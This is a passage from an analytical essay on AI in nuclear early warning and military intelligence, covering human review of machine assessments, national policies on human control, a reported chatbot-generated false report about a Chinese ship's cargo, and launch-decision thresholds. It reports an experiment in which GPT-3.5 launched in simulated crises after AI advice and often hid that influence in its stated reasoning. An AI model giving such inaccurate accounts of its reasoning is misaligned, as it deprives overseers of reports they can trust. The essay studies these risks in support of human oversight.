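If people's errors were independent of the AI's, the person, the AI or both would have been correct on 95 per cent of the birds and 88 per cent of the hotel reviews, so both tasks left plenty of room to improve on the AI. People nearly always chose the right answer on the birds when either they or the AI had it, but on the reviews they would have done better to copy the AI every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

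This counts against having an ordinary analyst review political forecasts from a leading AI program, because the program is probably the better forecaster. But in more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. We can therefore infer little from the results about a reviewer who judges separately, or about one who has information that the AI lacks.

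### Designs for an independent review

In the simplest design, the reviewer writes down a judgement before seeing the machine's. Everyone in the two aircraft experiments answered first, and some still switched from right answers to wrong ones. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show how much answering first helps.

The main benefit comes from keeping the reviewer's first answer. If the decision-maker receives it unchanged, next to any later revision, the reviewer can change his mind in response to the machine's assessment without erasing his independent judgement. The CIA did something similar in the 1970s when it gave analysts a separate chart for their hunches.

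Staying independent is much easier for a reviewer of a strategic assessment than for one responding to an alarm. An officer called to his screen by a siren already knows what the machine concluded. A partial solution is an alert that gives no conclusion. Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes the difference in a hospital, where a program can either tell a doctor to take a look at a patient or tell her what treatment to give. But even "take a look" is a hint if reviewers hear it only when the machine has found a threat. An agency could mix in cases that the machine judged harmless, which would also help it find threats the machine missed.

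Some direct evidence supports training on failures. In Tao's experiment, seeing one failure reduced launches to about the level of people with no AI. Stein reports that in aviation, exposing crews to deliberate failures works better than telling them that failures are possible, though it doesn't remove the bias. However, the failure that Tao's participants saw was a false alarm, and so was the test. The experiment had no case in which the AI correctly warned of an attack that the indicators didn't show. It's therefore unclear whether the training taught people to recognise a bad assessment or just to ignore the AI. Trainers should also include failures in which the machine misses an attack, or reviewers may learn only to dismiss alarms.

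The case for withholding confidence scores is weaker. Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together, and a score with a good record is useful information. But people do respond to signs of confidence, as the cadets did, and a rating like the "highest" on Petrov's screen can be badly misleading. It seems better to show the score after the reviewer has recorded a judgement than to withhold it.

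Explanations are no more reliable as a safeguard. In the study of diagnoses that Stein cites, biased AI advice made clinicians 11.3 percentage points less accurate than they were without AI, and 9.1 points less accurate when the advice came with explanations. The difference was not statistically significant. In the Israeli experiments, more information made people more willing to accept the AI's recommendations. This is an improvement if they were too sceptical before, but it doesn't show that they became better at spotting wrong recommendations.

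Giving the reviewer separate data is the safeguard with the best support from real nuclear alarms. Data taken directly from the sensors showed that the attack warnings of November 1979 and June 1980 were false. A reviewer of AI assessments would need some original reports and intercepts, not just the program's summaries of them. He can't read everything the program reads, so he will know less about most cases. The first table shows that his independence can still be worth this loss of information.

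Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had not flagged, perhaps because each member assumed somebody else had checked. In other experiments, people made fewer errors of both kinds when they felt personally accountable, but merely complying with a procedure did not have the same effect.

A separate team therefore needs a named person who answers for its judgement, as well as its own data and a way to reach the decision-maker. The American intelligence officer for warning had no such access in 1984, and his objections had no effect. Some of the team should come from outside the service that built the model, so that the team does not share the builders' doctrine. Its managers should judge it on its reasoning, not on how often it agrees with the machine.

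A second AI could review the assessment much faster than a person. Engineers can also control exactly what information it receives, which they can't do with a human reviewer. They can run it on the same case with and without the first AI's answer and measure how much that answer changes its conclusion.

Tao did this with two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, running each ten times per condition. Without AI advice, neither launched in the fifth crisis. With advice from the supposedly reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched in 90 per cent of runs and GPT-4 in 40 per cent. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 did not mention the advice and justified the strike by saying the indicators themselves looked dangerous. Anyone reading those explanations would have thought it had reached the conclusion independently. Both models are very old, and current ones may behave differently, but the result is a good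 reason not to show one program's conclusion to another.

Keeping the programs apart prevents only this kind of copying. Two models trained on much the same text may produce the same wrong assessment of an adversary without any contact. Tao recommends training them on different data. This should help, but it would be hard to find two large bodies of text about a country's nuclear intentions that don't repeat the same experts and assumptions. A second AI is therefore better suited to finding arithmetic errors, missing reports and double counting than to confirming a judgement about intent.

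An agency can also measure the independence of its human reviewers, though less precisely. In an exercise, it could give all reviewers the same evidence, add a wrong machine assessment for some of them, and compare the two groups' answers. The wrong assessments should include both false alarms and false reassurances. The exercise would have to run on computers separate from the warning system, because NORAD's test data caused the false alarm of November 1979.

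## AI in warning and intelligence today, and the rules on human control

By late 2026 the American military was using modern AI widely for intelligence and conventional targeting, but there was much less public evidence that it was using AI in the systems that detect nuclear missiles. Most official promises of human control apply to the decision to use nuclear weapons. They barely cover intelligence work, where AI has already caused a serious false alarm.

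### What the United States is using

Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' February 2025 workshop thought the country was probably exploring machine learning for its nuclear command systems, in addition to the rule-based programs that already combine warning data. They did not know whether it was considering generative AI. Later that year, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command-and-control systems.

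These two accounts differ partly because the workshop counted rule-based programs as AI. By that definition, "AI in early warning" might include NORAD's computers of 1979. But Shanahan's statement is also hard to reconcile with a remark he quotes. General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", and that the AI would remain subordinate to people.

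Old equipment has slowed the adoption of AI. The American nuclear command network includes more than 200 separate programmes, and the workshop's participants thought much of it was too old to run current AI. They saw the delay as a chance to set rules before the software is installed.

AI is already reaching intelligence analysts. In May 2026 the Department of Defense announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks. According to *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026), the AI is meant, among other things, to "streamline data synthesis" and support soldiers' decisions. None of this is formally part of nuclear command, but the people who advise a president in a crisis read intelligence reports from the same military.

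AI is also used in targeting, where bad data can get through. On the first day of the war with Iran in 2026, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. It was part of a barrage against 1,000 targets that day. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) reports that outdated data was the likely cause and that the role of Maven, the Pentagon's AI command system, is still in question. Palantir, which makes Maven, has since changed the system to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation.

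Most of the public evidence on AI in missile defence concerns plans. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, mentions partnerships between Northrop Grumman and the AI firm Camgian, and between BAE and Scale AI. These are contractors' announcements and don't show that the technology works. It is also unclear how far the software Agahi described, which is meant to reduce false missile tracks, has progressed beyond development. The Pentagon complains that its existing tools have difficulty telling closely spaced objects apart.

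### A request for answers within five seconds

That complaint comes from a request to companies by the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. The request, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, has a deadline of 24 September 2026. It describes software that would combine radar and other sensor data, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. The software would also try to attribute each event to a particular actor or weapon, and to predict "threat behaviors" that human analysts could not find alone.

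The software must show new data within five seconds of receiving it, and preferably within two. This limits the computer's delay, not how long an officer may think. But DIU wants the alerts to support an analyst in the loop, a person who only supervises, or a fully automated process. The software would also send its results straight to other machines.

DIU did not mention nuclear weapons, and Peck discusses the project as missile defence. The project matters here because it would merge sensor data with intelligence, which warning officers have so far been able to weigh separately. During the false alarms of the Cold War, officers drew on what they knew about the other side to judge sensor reports. If the software has already factored in the intelligence, an officer who doesn't realise this may count it twice when judging the alert.

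Suppose the chance of an attack today is one in a million, and a sensor alarm multiplies the odds by 990, as in the earlier example. Intelligence reports of unusual preparations multiply them by another 100. Software that combines everything correctly will put the chance of an attack at about 9 per cent. An officer who has read the same reports might assume that figure reflects only the sensor evidence, and adjust it for the reports himself. He would then get about 91 per cent by counting the reports twice, although neither he nor the software made an arithmetic mistake.

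DIU's requirements partly address this problem. The software must show its reasoning, its confidence and the origin of its data, and the company must let the government examine the models and the training data. An officer who can see that the alert already includes a certain intelligence report knows not to count it again, though he may not have time to check.

DIU also sees the ability to generate or use synthetic data as an advantage, although simulated threats reflect their designers' beliefs about the enemy. All of this describes what DIU wants, and companies had only just submitted their proposals.

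### Russia and China

Much less is public about the other large nuclear powers. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes nuclear command systems as opaque and very different between countries.

Russia's best-known automated system is Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which the Soviet Union built to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed its leaders. In ChinaTalk's conversation *Nukes and AI*, former American official Chris McGuire says he thinks Russia automated the response because it doesn't trust its own people to carry out a launch order. That is an American's view of a rival, and it may be unfair. Perimeter is for use after an attack has landed, so it is weak evidence about how Russia uses AI to judge whether one is coming.

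The available evidence on China consists mainly of its experts' concerns. Su and colleagues cite Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai cyberspace specialist, who worries that the opacity of AI in systems such as nuclear control could lead people to doubt its decisions in an emergency. They also note that fear of missing a fast or stealthy strike may push states to adopt AI sooner, and refer to research on China's nuclear posture. Earlier adoption would make sense for China, since a country with a smaller arsenal has more to lose from a missed attack.

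The secrecy can itself do harm. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop worried that states would assume the worst about each other, for example that a rival had connected its warning system directly to its missiles. A government that believed this would have reason to fear the rival's false alarms as well as its intentions.

### The report on the Chinese ship

The clearest case of an AI assessment nearly causing a dangerous military action came from ordinary intelligence work in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026) described it for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four anonymous sources.

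An analyst in the American special operations forces asked a chatbot about intelligence from Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, on the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

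The report circulated across the military, which made plans to intercept the ship. Two of the sources said armed Americans were preparing to board it. One of those two, and a third source, said military aircraft were in the air. Officials looked more closely at the report only just before the operation, and discovered that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war".

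CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Its use of secret intercepts suggests a government system, unless the analyst had put them into a commercial chatbot. Neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii responded to CNN's request for comment, so the account rests on the four sources.

As Keating points out, CNN's account also does not explain how the error was discovered. This is the most important gap for judging the human check. If officials always trace a report's sources before boarding a foreign ship, the case is good evidence that human screening works, although here it worked very late. If someone just happened to ask where the report came from, the next false report may get through. Any similar error that went unnoticed would not have been reported.

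It is also hard to know how close to war the two countries came. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) treats the case as one that could have led to human extinction, but that outcome would have required several further steps, none of which was certain. The United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, by its own account because of an intelligence error, and no war followed. A boarding in the middle of another war could still have led to shooting, which would have been serious in itself. Biddle is right that a person was directly supervising the chatbot the whole time.

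### What is new about such a report

People have made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and an inspection found none. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who did not ask about the source of their data. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see where the data came from.

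Keating calls the case a textbook example of automation bias. This probably fits the analyst, but it doesn't fit the officers who planned the boarding, because they apparently did not know that a program had reached the conclusion. They trusted a report in the usual format, which was reasonable when only a trained analyst could write one, because the format was indirect evidence that someone had read the sources and thought about them. A chatbot can now produce the same format without that work.

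The KGB's London residency did something similar by hand in 1984, when it sent Moscow a newspaper story as a top-priority cable. But an officer had to decide to send it, and could send only a limited number of such cables.

A small number of unchecked reports can make all the others less trustworthy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that analysts who trace their sources mistake harmless cargo for nuclear components once in 1,000 cases, and a chatbot does so once in 50. If one report in ten comes from the chatbot and nobody checks it, the overall rate of false reports nearly triples, from 1 to 2.9 per 1,000 harmless cargoes, and about 69 per cent of the false reports come from the chatbot. A commander who can't tell which reports came from the chatbot has to trust all of them less, including those from careful analysts. This effect doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

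This poses a problem for the argument that people should independently check machine-generated assessments before anyone acts on them. Petrov knew that a computer had raised the alarm, but someone who receives a well-written report may not know that it contains a machine-generated assessment to check. The report may also reach a reviewer twice, once directly and once in another analyst's AI-written summary, and look like two sources.

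The conditions that led to the error seem to be common. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy to give leading AI models to the department's three million personnel, at all levels of classification. Officials told Lillis and Cohen that tools and safety standards vary across the government, and that there is no single standard for verifying the tools' output. One source said other false outputs had turned up in the intelligence agencies. Some older officials thought AI had increased the pressure on analysts to publish quickly, and several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust it uncritically.

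The case shows that a false report from a chatbot can reach an armed boarding party without anyone checking its sources. But nobody has published how many reports analysts write with AI, or how often human analysts make comparable errors, so one case can't show that chatbots are worse or justify keeping them out of military intelligence.

### What the rules cover

No existing rule would clearly have stopped the report. People made every decision that led to the planned boarding, and nuclear use was not in question. A more useful test is whether the rules would apply to a similar report about preparations for a nuclear attack.

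| Commitment | The decision to use nuclear weapons | The assessments that lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Covered | Covered if "critical" |
| US defence act for 2025 | Covers carrying out the president's decision | No human required |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Covered | Not covered |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, May 2026 | In the first draft only | Not clearly, even in the first draft |
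| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | Apparently covered | Unclear |

The American review of 2022 contains the broadest promise, because it requires a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" the president's decisions on nuclear use as well as executing them. An assessment that an attack is coming clearly informs such a decision, but the promise is a single sentence that doesn't specify which actions are critical. A satellite warning would surely count, while an intelligence report that makes officials slightly more suspicious of China six months before a crisis probably wouldn't.

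The history of the sentence also suggests a narrower reading. According to ChinaTalk, McGuire proposed in 2021, while working at the White House, that the United States promise not to use AI for nuclear decisions. Pentagon officials found the idea odd, and he thinks it got into the review almost because the officials had more pressing concerns. McGuire wants the restriction to apply to the decision to use nuclear weapons, and considers it "profoundly wrong" to read it as a ban on AI in the command system. A Pentagon spokesperson has since said the policy has not changed, but described it as keeping a human in the loop for any decision to employ nuclear weapons, and did not mention the part about informing that decision.

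Britain and France joined the United States in making a similar promise in a 2022 paper for a UN meeting. The promise covers actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use but, as Shanahan notes, does not mention AI. The State Department then put nearly the same sentence into a draft declaration on military AI that it wanted other countries to support, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

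*Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo, quotes section 1638 of the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year, a statement of policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, the other guest on ChinaTalk and a former White House arms control official, thinks this goes further than the 2022 review, because it could require a human action from every commander who carries out the order. That seems right about execution, but the act is weaker on assessments. By Vaddi's account, Congress encouraged the use of machine learning to combine sensor data and intelligence, and told the Defense Department to ensure AI does not add risks to strategic forces.

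In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi, whose government spent about two years working for this, describes it as the same sentence in both sides' accounts of the meeting rather than an agreement. He still counts it as a success, and McGuire notes that China seldom wants to say anything about nuclear policy. The sentence covers only the launch decision, so a Chinese or American leader who personally decided to launch because of a chatbot's false report would not violate it.

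In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the possible risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications, a term that normally includes warning systems. General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and several nuclear-armed countries voted against this one.

At their 2026 review conference, the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, considered language on human control over those weapons. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the first draft of the final document referred to maintaining human control and to reducing the risks of new technologies, including interference in command and control. The fourth draft omitted both references and kept only discussions of the risks and benefits of such technologies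 and voluntary steps against miscalculation. InDepthNews reports that Russia alone had opposed the language on AI.

The conference then failed to agree on any document, for the third time in a row. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* lists the conflict in the Middle East and Iran's nuclear programme among the main disputes; AI was not the reason for the failure. Even a successful conference would have produced no promise of human control, and the next one is in 2031.

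The newest and vaguest understanding came after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. Bessent called the agreement one of the trip's major achievements (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He said that humans should be involved in any military decision that "SI" (superintelligence, the administration's term for advanced AI) makes, and that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*).

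This understanding covers much more than nuclear weapons, but it applies to decisions and actions, not to intelligence reports. The planned boarding of the Chinese ship would have satisfied it completely, since humans were involved throughout. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

Su and colleagues find that states broadly agree that people should control nuclear decisions, but have not agreed on which actions this includes. Part of the reason may be that a promise limited to launches is easy to make. No leader wants a machine to launch the country's missiles, so a leader loses nothing by giving up that option. A promise about assessments would affect thousands of analysts and programs, and other countries would find it very hard to verify.

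### Proposals for closing the gap

The simplest proposal is Shanahan's, that the United States should at least require anyone who uses generative AI in an assessment supporting nuclear planning to disclose it. He also argues that leaders must understand what part AI played in the intelligence and recommendations they receive. Disclosure would directly address the problem of fluent reports, because readers can allow for a chatbot's errors only if they know one was used.

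Shanahan's minimum rule would not have covered the report on the ship, which had nothing to do with nuclear planning, yet he warns that AI output from other work can reach nuclear planners without a label. If the rule were extended to all intelligence and analysts soon used AI for nearly every report, a label that only mentioned AI would appear on nearly all of them and give the reader no information. A more useful label would describe what the AI did, so that readers could distinguish harmless grammar correction from identification of the cargo, which is the report's main claim.

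The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, prefers a broader inspection. Its *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) recommends that every nuclear-armed country carry out fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic study of how to prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use. Earlier reviews could assume that systems mostly behave as designed, that engineers can test them adequately, and that human judgement remains central, but AI may undermine all three assumptions.

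The organisation also argues that a human in the loop is not enough, because it is unclear what human control means when leaders rely on assessments written by AI. This is the right question, and an independent review could identify those assessments. But software changes faster than a periodic review can follow. DIU wants its threat software to update its models of enemy weapons in real time, so the version reviewers examined might be replaced within days. A review that starts from the nuclear forces might also miss a special operations analyst who uses a chatbot, even though the analyst's report could matter greatly in a crisis with China.

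The policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists proposes a standard way to assess the risks of AI before it enters the nuclear weapons complex. Testers would measure how often a model produces false statements under realistic conditions, using data like those it would process in service. They would attack the system to see how it and its operators react. They would also watch operators use it while tired, distracted or under pressure. This last test is the most relevant to an independent check. The Pentagon's AI office and STRATCOM would apply the framework.

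This is more concrete than any of the international promises, and it would produce evidence that doesn't currently exist in public. Participants in the Federation's workshop knew of no agreed American guidance or measure for judging proposals to add AI to nuclear command. Their report recommends comparing AI with other ways to reach the same goal. If the goal is to give the president more time, for instance, a change in doctrine might do that with less risk than new software.

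The proposals would make an independent human screen possible by showing where machine-generated assessments enter the process and how often they are wrong. To create one, someone would still have to give a named person the original evidence and the authority to delay an assessment, and extend the arrangement beyond the nuclear forces.

### The case for more AI in warning

Many people who support human control over launch also want more AI in warning. On ChinaTalk, McGuire said AI has to be throughout the nuclear command system and will be hugely beneficial for detection. Vaddi thinks faster detection and better analysis might give a president more time and better information when deciding, for example, whether to respond at once or ride out an attack. The program's host, Jordan Schneider, compared intelligence analysis to driving. He would now always choose a driverless taxi over an average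 human driver, and he expects AI to be more thorough than a "sleep-deprived 25-year-old".

Vaddi agreed that this was probably right, but said that using nuclear weapons is a political decision that a president has to make. That is a good argument against letting AI decide on a launch, but it doesn't address the host's point about who should work out what is happening in the Kremlin. If a program does that better than a tired analyst, keeping it out also carries risks, of false alarms as well as missed attacks.

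The case for AI is strongest for sensors, because they detect real objects every day and engineers can measure whether a new program makes fewer mistakes than an old one. The workshop's participants likewise thought AI was most useful where there are clear measures of success, real data and human oversight. They were more worried about using it to predict how an adversary will behave, and some feared that faster analysis would encourage faster decisions instead of giving leaders more time.

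There is little data for training AI to judge intentions. Su and colleagues think this scarcity pushes developers towards large language models, and cite several studies and war games in which such models contributed to escalation or nuclear use. Those results are a reason not to let the models choose a response. They are weaker evidence about how well the models judge intentions, because a model can attack too readily in a game and still judge correctly what the other side is doing. Models have also improved a great deal since the earlier studies.

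Using more AI could support an independent check. McGuire points out that people can use AI to detect false information as well as to produce it. A program could list the intercepts and documents behind each main claim in every intelligence report, so that a reviewer would not have to search for them. In the case of the ship, the program would have shown which manifest entries or intercepts pointed to nuclear components. An officer who knew the subject could then have examined them before any aircraft took off.

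## Whether there is time for a human check, and what errors cost

The last premise of the argument is that a human check prevents more harm from false alarms than it causes through delay and missed attacks. Whether this is true depends on how much time the reviewer has, and on how bad it would be to act on a false warning or to wait during a real attack.

### Minutes for an alarm, weeks for an assessment

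The table combines estimates for the early 1980s by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB) with current ones by the Congressional Research Service and the physicist Theodore Postol (2024). The current American figures are flight times, but satellites detect a launch within about a minute.

| Attack | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| American land-based missiles on the Soviet Union, before new sensors | 13 minutes |
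| The same, from 1983 | 30 minutes |
| American submarine missiles on Moscow, from 1983 | just over 15 minutes |
| Pershing II missiles on Moscow, by Soviet calculations | 8 minutes |
| Russian land-based missiles on the United States, today | 30 minutes |
| Russian submarine missiles on the United States, today | 15 minutes |
| American submarine missiles on Russia, today | 7 to 8 minutes |

The Soviet Union had just gained warning time by building radars and satellites when NATO brought the Pershing II to West Germany in late 1983. The estimate that the missile could reach Moscow in eight minutes was partly a mistake. Warsaw Pact sources gave it a range of 2,500 kilometres, but it could fly only 1,800, not far enough to reach Moscow from the planned sites.

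PFIAB thought Soviet leaders would usually have had at most ten minutes to decide once their officers had confirmed an attack. In that time, the leaders would have had to confer, agree and send orders to the General Staff, probably while moving to a bunker. Marshal Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, seems to have doubted that the old and ill leaders could do it.

An American president would be under similar pressure. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative says two or three at best. Launching the missiles takes much of the available time. A 1975 RAND study, published by the National Security Archive, estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. If the first enemy warheads land 30 minutes after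 launch, the president has to decide by about minute 23. Radar can confirm the attack at around minute ten, which leaves about 13 minutes to evaluate it, brief the president and choose a response. If the warheads come from a submarine and land after 15 minutes, the president has to decide by about minute eight.

Petrov made his decision in under five minutes, and American officers dismissed the alarm of November 1979 in under six. A check of that length fits into a 30-minute missile flight but takes up most of an eight-minute one. Postol told the journalist David Shipler (2022) that leaders in Moscow would have "no ability to assess the situation" if they seemed to be under general attack. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian forces, told Shipler that Russia's radars detect missiles too late to be a useful check on its satellites.

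Better technology won't add much time for a human check. For a study ordered by Congress, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) looked for ways to give the president more time. They concluded that even perfect sensors would gain only seconds or minutes, because the missiles' flight time sets the limit. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) hopes that AI in early warning could give leaders longer to decide. It might save a few minutes by combining data faster, but she warns that operators may lack the time or information to challenge a wrong answer.

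Chambers and colleagues expected more from noticing an adversary's preparations earlier, so that advisers could work out options before any missile was launched. They also thought a nuclear decision would most likely follow a limited nuclear strike in a regional war, which would leave hours or days to respond. But if governments rely on strategic assessments to gain time, errors in those assessments become more dangerous.

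People have much longer to check a strategic assessment. VRYAN's results reportedly went to the Politburo once a month. Even if the Soviet Union would have attacked once its score fell below 40, which is doubtful, people would have had a few weeks, enough time to question the assumption that a stronger America would strike. But this time can shrink. According to PFIAB, participants in a classified Soviet military discussion in the mid-1980s thought the crisis before a surprise attack might last only a few hours, rather than the days or months the Soviets had expected earlier. Reviewers therefore need to examine a standing assessment before a crisis begins.

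### How sure a leader should be before acting

Let p be the probability that an attack is real. Let A be the harm from acting when there is no attack. Let W be the extra harm a real attack does because nobody acted on the warning. W excludes the destruction that the attack would cause anyway.

The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × A, and the expected cost of waiting is p × W. Acting is better only if p × W is larger than (1 − p) × A, which means:

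p > A ÷ (A + W)

Suppose starting a nuclear war by mistake does 100 points of harm. A country with many missiles on submarines at sea can still retaliate after a first strike, so waiting might add only one point of harm if an attack is real. The country should then launch only if the chance of an attack is above 99 per cent.

The Soviet Union expected to lose far more. PFIAB estimated that the surviving Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed. If Soviet leaders considered the complete failure of their war plan as bad as starting a war by mistake, and believed an immediate launch would deliver all 6,100 warheads, waiting would lose them 75 points and the threshold would be 57 per cent.

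The next table applies both thresholds to the imaginary sensors from the discussion of Bayes' rule.

| What the sensors report | Chance of attack | Forces survive (threshold 99%) | Most forces lost (threshold 57%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two alarms, independent sensors, ordinary day | 50% | Wait | Wait |
| One alarm, crisis | 50% | Wait | Wait |
| Two alarms, shared fault, crisis | 66% | Wait | Launch |
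| Two alarms, independent sensors, crisis | 99.9% | Launch | Launch |

In the third row, the two countries have the same evidence, but only the vulnerable one launches. Its launch would be a mistake about one time in three.

A threshold of 57 per cent is probably too low even on Soviet assumptions. PFIAB estimated that about 4,500 Soviet warheads were in silos ready to launch within minutes, so an immediate launch could not have delivered all 6,100. If launching immediately had raised the share delivered from a quarter to three quarters, waiting would have reduced it by 50 percentage points. The threshold would then be 67 per cent, and in the third row the country would narrowly decide to wait.

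It is also unclear why a leader should value the missing warheads so highly. The surviving quarter was about 1,500 warheads, enough to destroy every large American city. A leader who only wanted to be able to threaten retaliation might put the loss from waiting at five points, which would give a threshold of 95 per cent.

Leaders may also underestimate the cost of acting wrongly, because people's feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of deaths. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, describe an experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults considered a nuclear strike to end an imaginary war with Iran. Support was 31.6 per cent among those told that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 per cent among those told that it would kill 2 million. A leader who felt A as a twentieth of its real size would lower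 the threshold in the last example from 95 to 50 per cent.

When the participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using either one rose to 40 per cent. Comparing the options made people more sensitive to the number of deaths, but it also made 100,000 deaths look moderate. The participants were members of the public, and officials may be more careful. Still, it seems wise to estimate these harms before a crisis.

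The threshold is much lower for actions that a government can reverse. If sending bomber crews to their aircraft by mistake does one point of harm, and failing to send them in a real attack does 20, the threshold is about 5 per cent. This is a reason to let officers take some precautions before a reviewer has finished. But A has to include how the adversary might react, so the same precaution can be much more harmful in a crisis.

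The formula can also estimate the value of a check. If a government would otherwise launch, and a reviewer rejects 90 per cent of false alarms but also 10 per cent of real ones, the check prevents an expected loss of 0.9 × (1 − p) × A and adds one of 0.1 × p × W. With the Soviet numbers (A = 100, W = 75), the check is worthwhile unless the chance of an attack is above 92 per cent. For the country whose forces survive, the threshold is 99.9 per cent.

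These figures apply only if the reviewer finishes in time. If he doesn't, waiting for him amounts to riding out the attack, and the check is worthwhile only when the chance of an attack is below the original threshold of 57 or 99 per cent. Even a slow check is therefore worthwhile in nearly every case for a country with survivable forces, but it may not be for a country with vulnerable forces and eight minutes' warning.

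### A strike on the leadership

A country that delayed could lose its ability to order a response as well as its missiles, because the first warheads might kill its leaders or cut their communications. PFIAB thought that probably no more than three Soviet politicians could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and that without their codes the missiles would stay in their silos. Chambers and colleagues consider an attack on the leadership the most worrying threat to a president's decision time, especially if it used cruise missiles or hypersonic gliders, which American warning sensors are poorly placed to detect.

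A government can delegate launch authority in advance so that its forces can retaliate even if its leaders die. But Postol told Shipler that giving that authority to people in the field risks a huge, uncontrolled launch.

The Soviet Union found a narrower solution, part of which is known as Perimeter or the Dead Hand. Podvig's blog Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019) explains it partly from notes by Gennady Khromov, who had worked for decades on Soviet weapons programmes. When the warning system detects an attack, the leaders can issue a preliminary command, which makes a launch possible and authorises the military to retaliate if certain conditions are met. One condition is probably a loss of communication with the leaders. Another, apparently essential, is that nuclear weapons have exploded on the country's territory.

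The leaders therefore don't have to make an irreversible decision while the missiles are in the air. If the alarm is false, there are no explosions and no launch. Khromov wrote that the Soviet Union preferred to retaliate after riding out an attack, partly because this gave it more time to decide. It also spent heavily in the 1980s on missiles that could take off during a nuclear attack. This made waiting less risky, because missiles still in their silos when the first warheads landed might remain usable.

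Bruce Blair described both countries' systems very differently, writing that they were geared to launch on warning, which amounted to "going to war by checklist" (quoted in Lewis 2007, *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert*). Podvig admits that no outsider knows whether Russia has the option to launch on warning today. Some remarks by Vladimir Putin suggest that it does, but Podvig sees no reason for the old principles to have changed, because Russia's geography is the same.

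Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (September 2026) drew on procurement records to report a large construction project at a Russian command bunker. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, replied that Russia had never switched the doomsday system off. He accepts that Russia recently finished a major upgrade of the bunker, but sees no sign that this changed how the system works. He is probably right that the upgrade is not a sign of paranoia, since a command system that can survive an attack makes it safer to wait.

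Once the leaders have issued Perimeter's preliminary command, the remaining safeguard depends on correctly detecting explosions and a loss of contact. A nuclear accident at a base, together with a communications failure, might look like a strike on the leadership. An independent check would be useful both before the preliminary command and before the launch.

According to *Insurance against apocalypse*, an article by the Belarusian state publisher SB News, Putin said on 1 October 2026 that the 1983 alarm could have ended very differently with AI in Petrov's place. This is at least public support for human judgement from the man who controls Russia's weapons, but we can learn little from it about how much judgement his officers are allowed to use.

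### Deterrence and launch under attack

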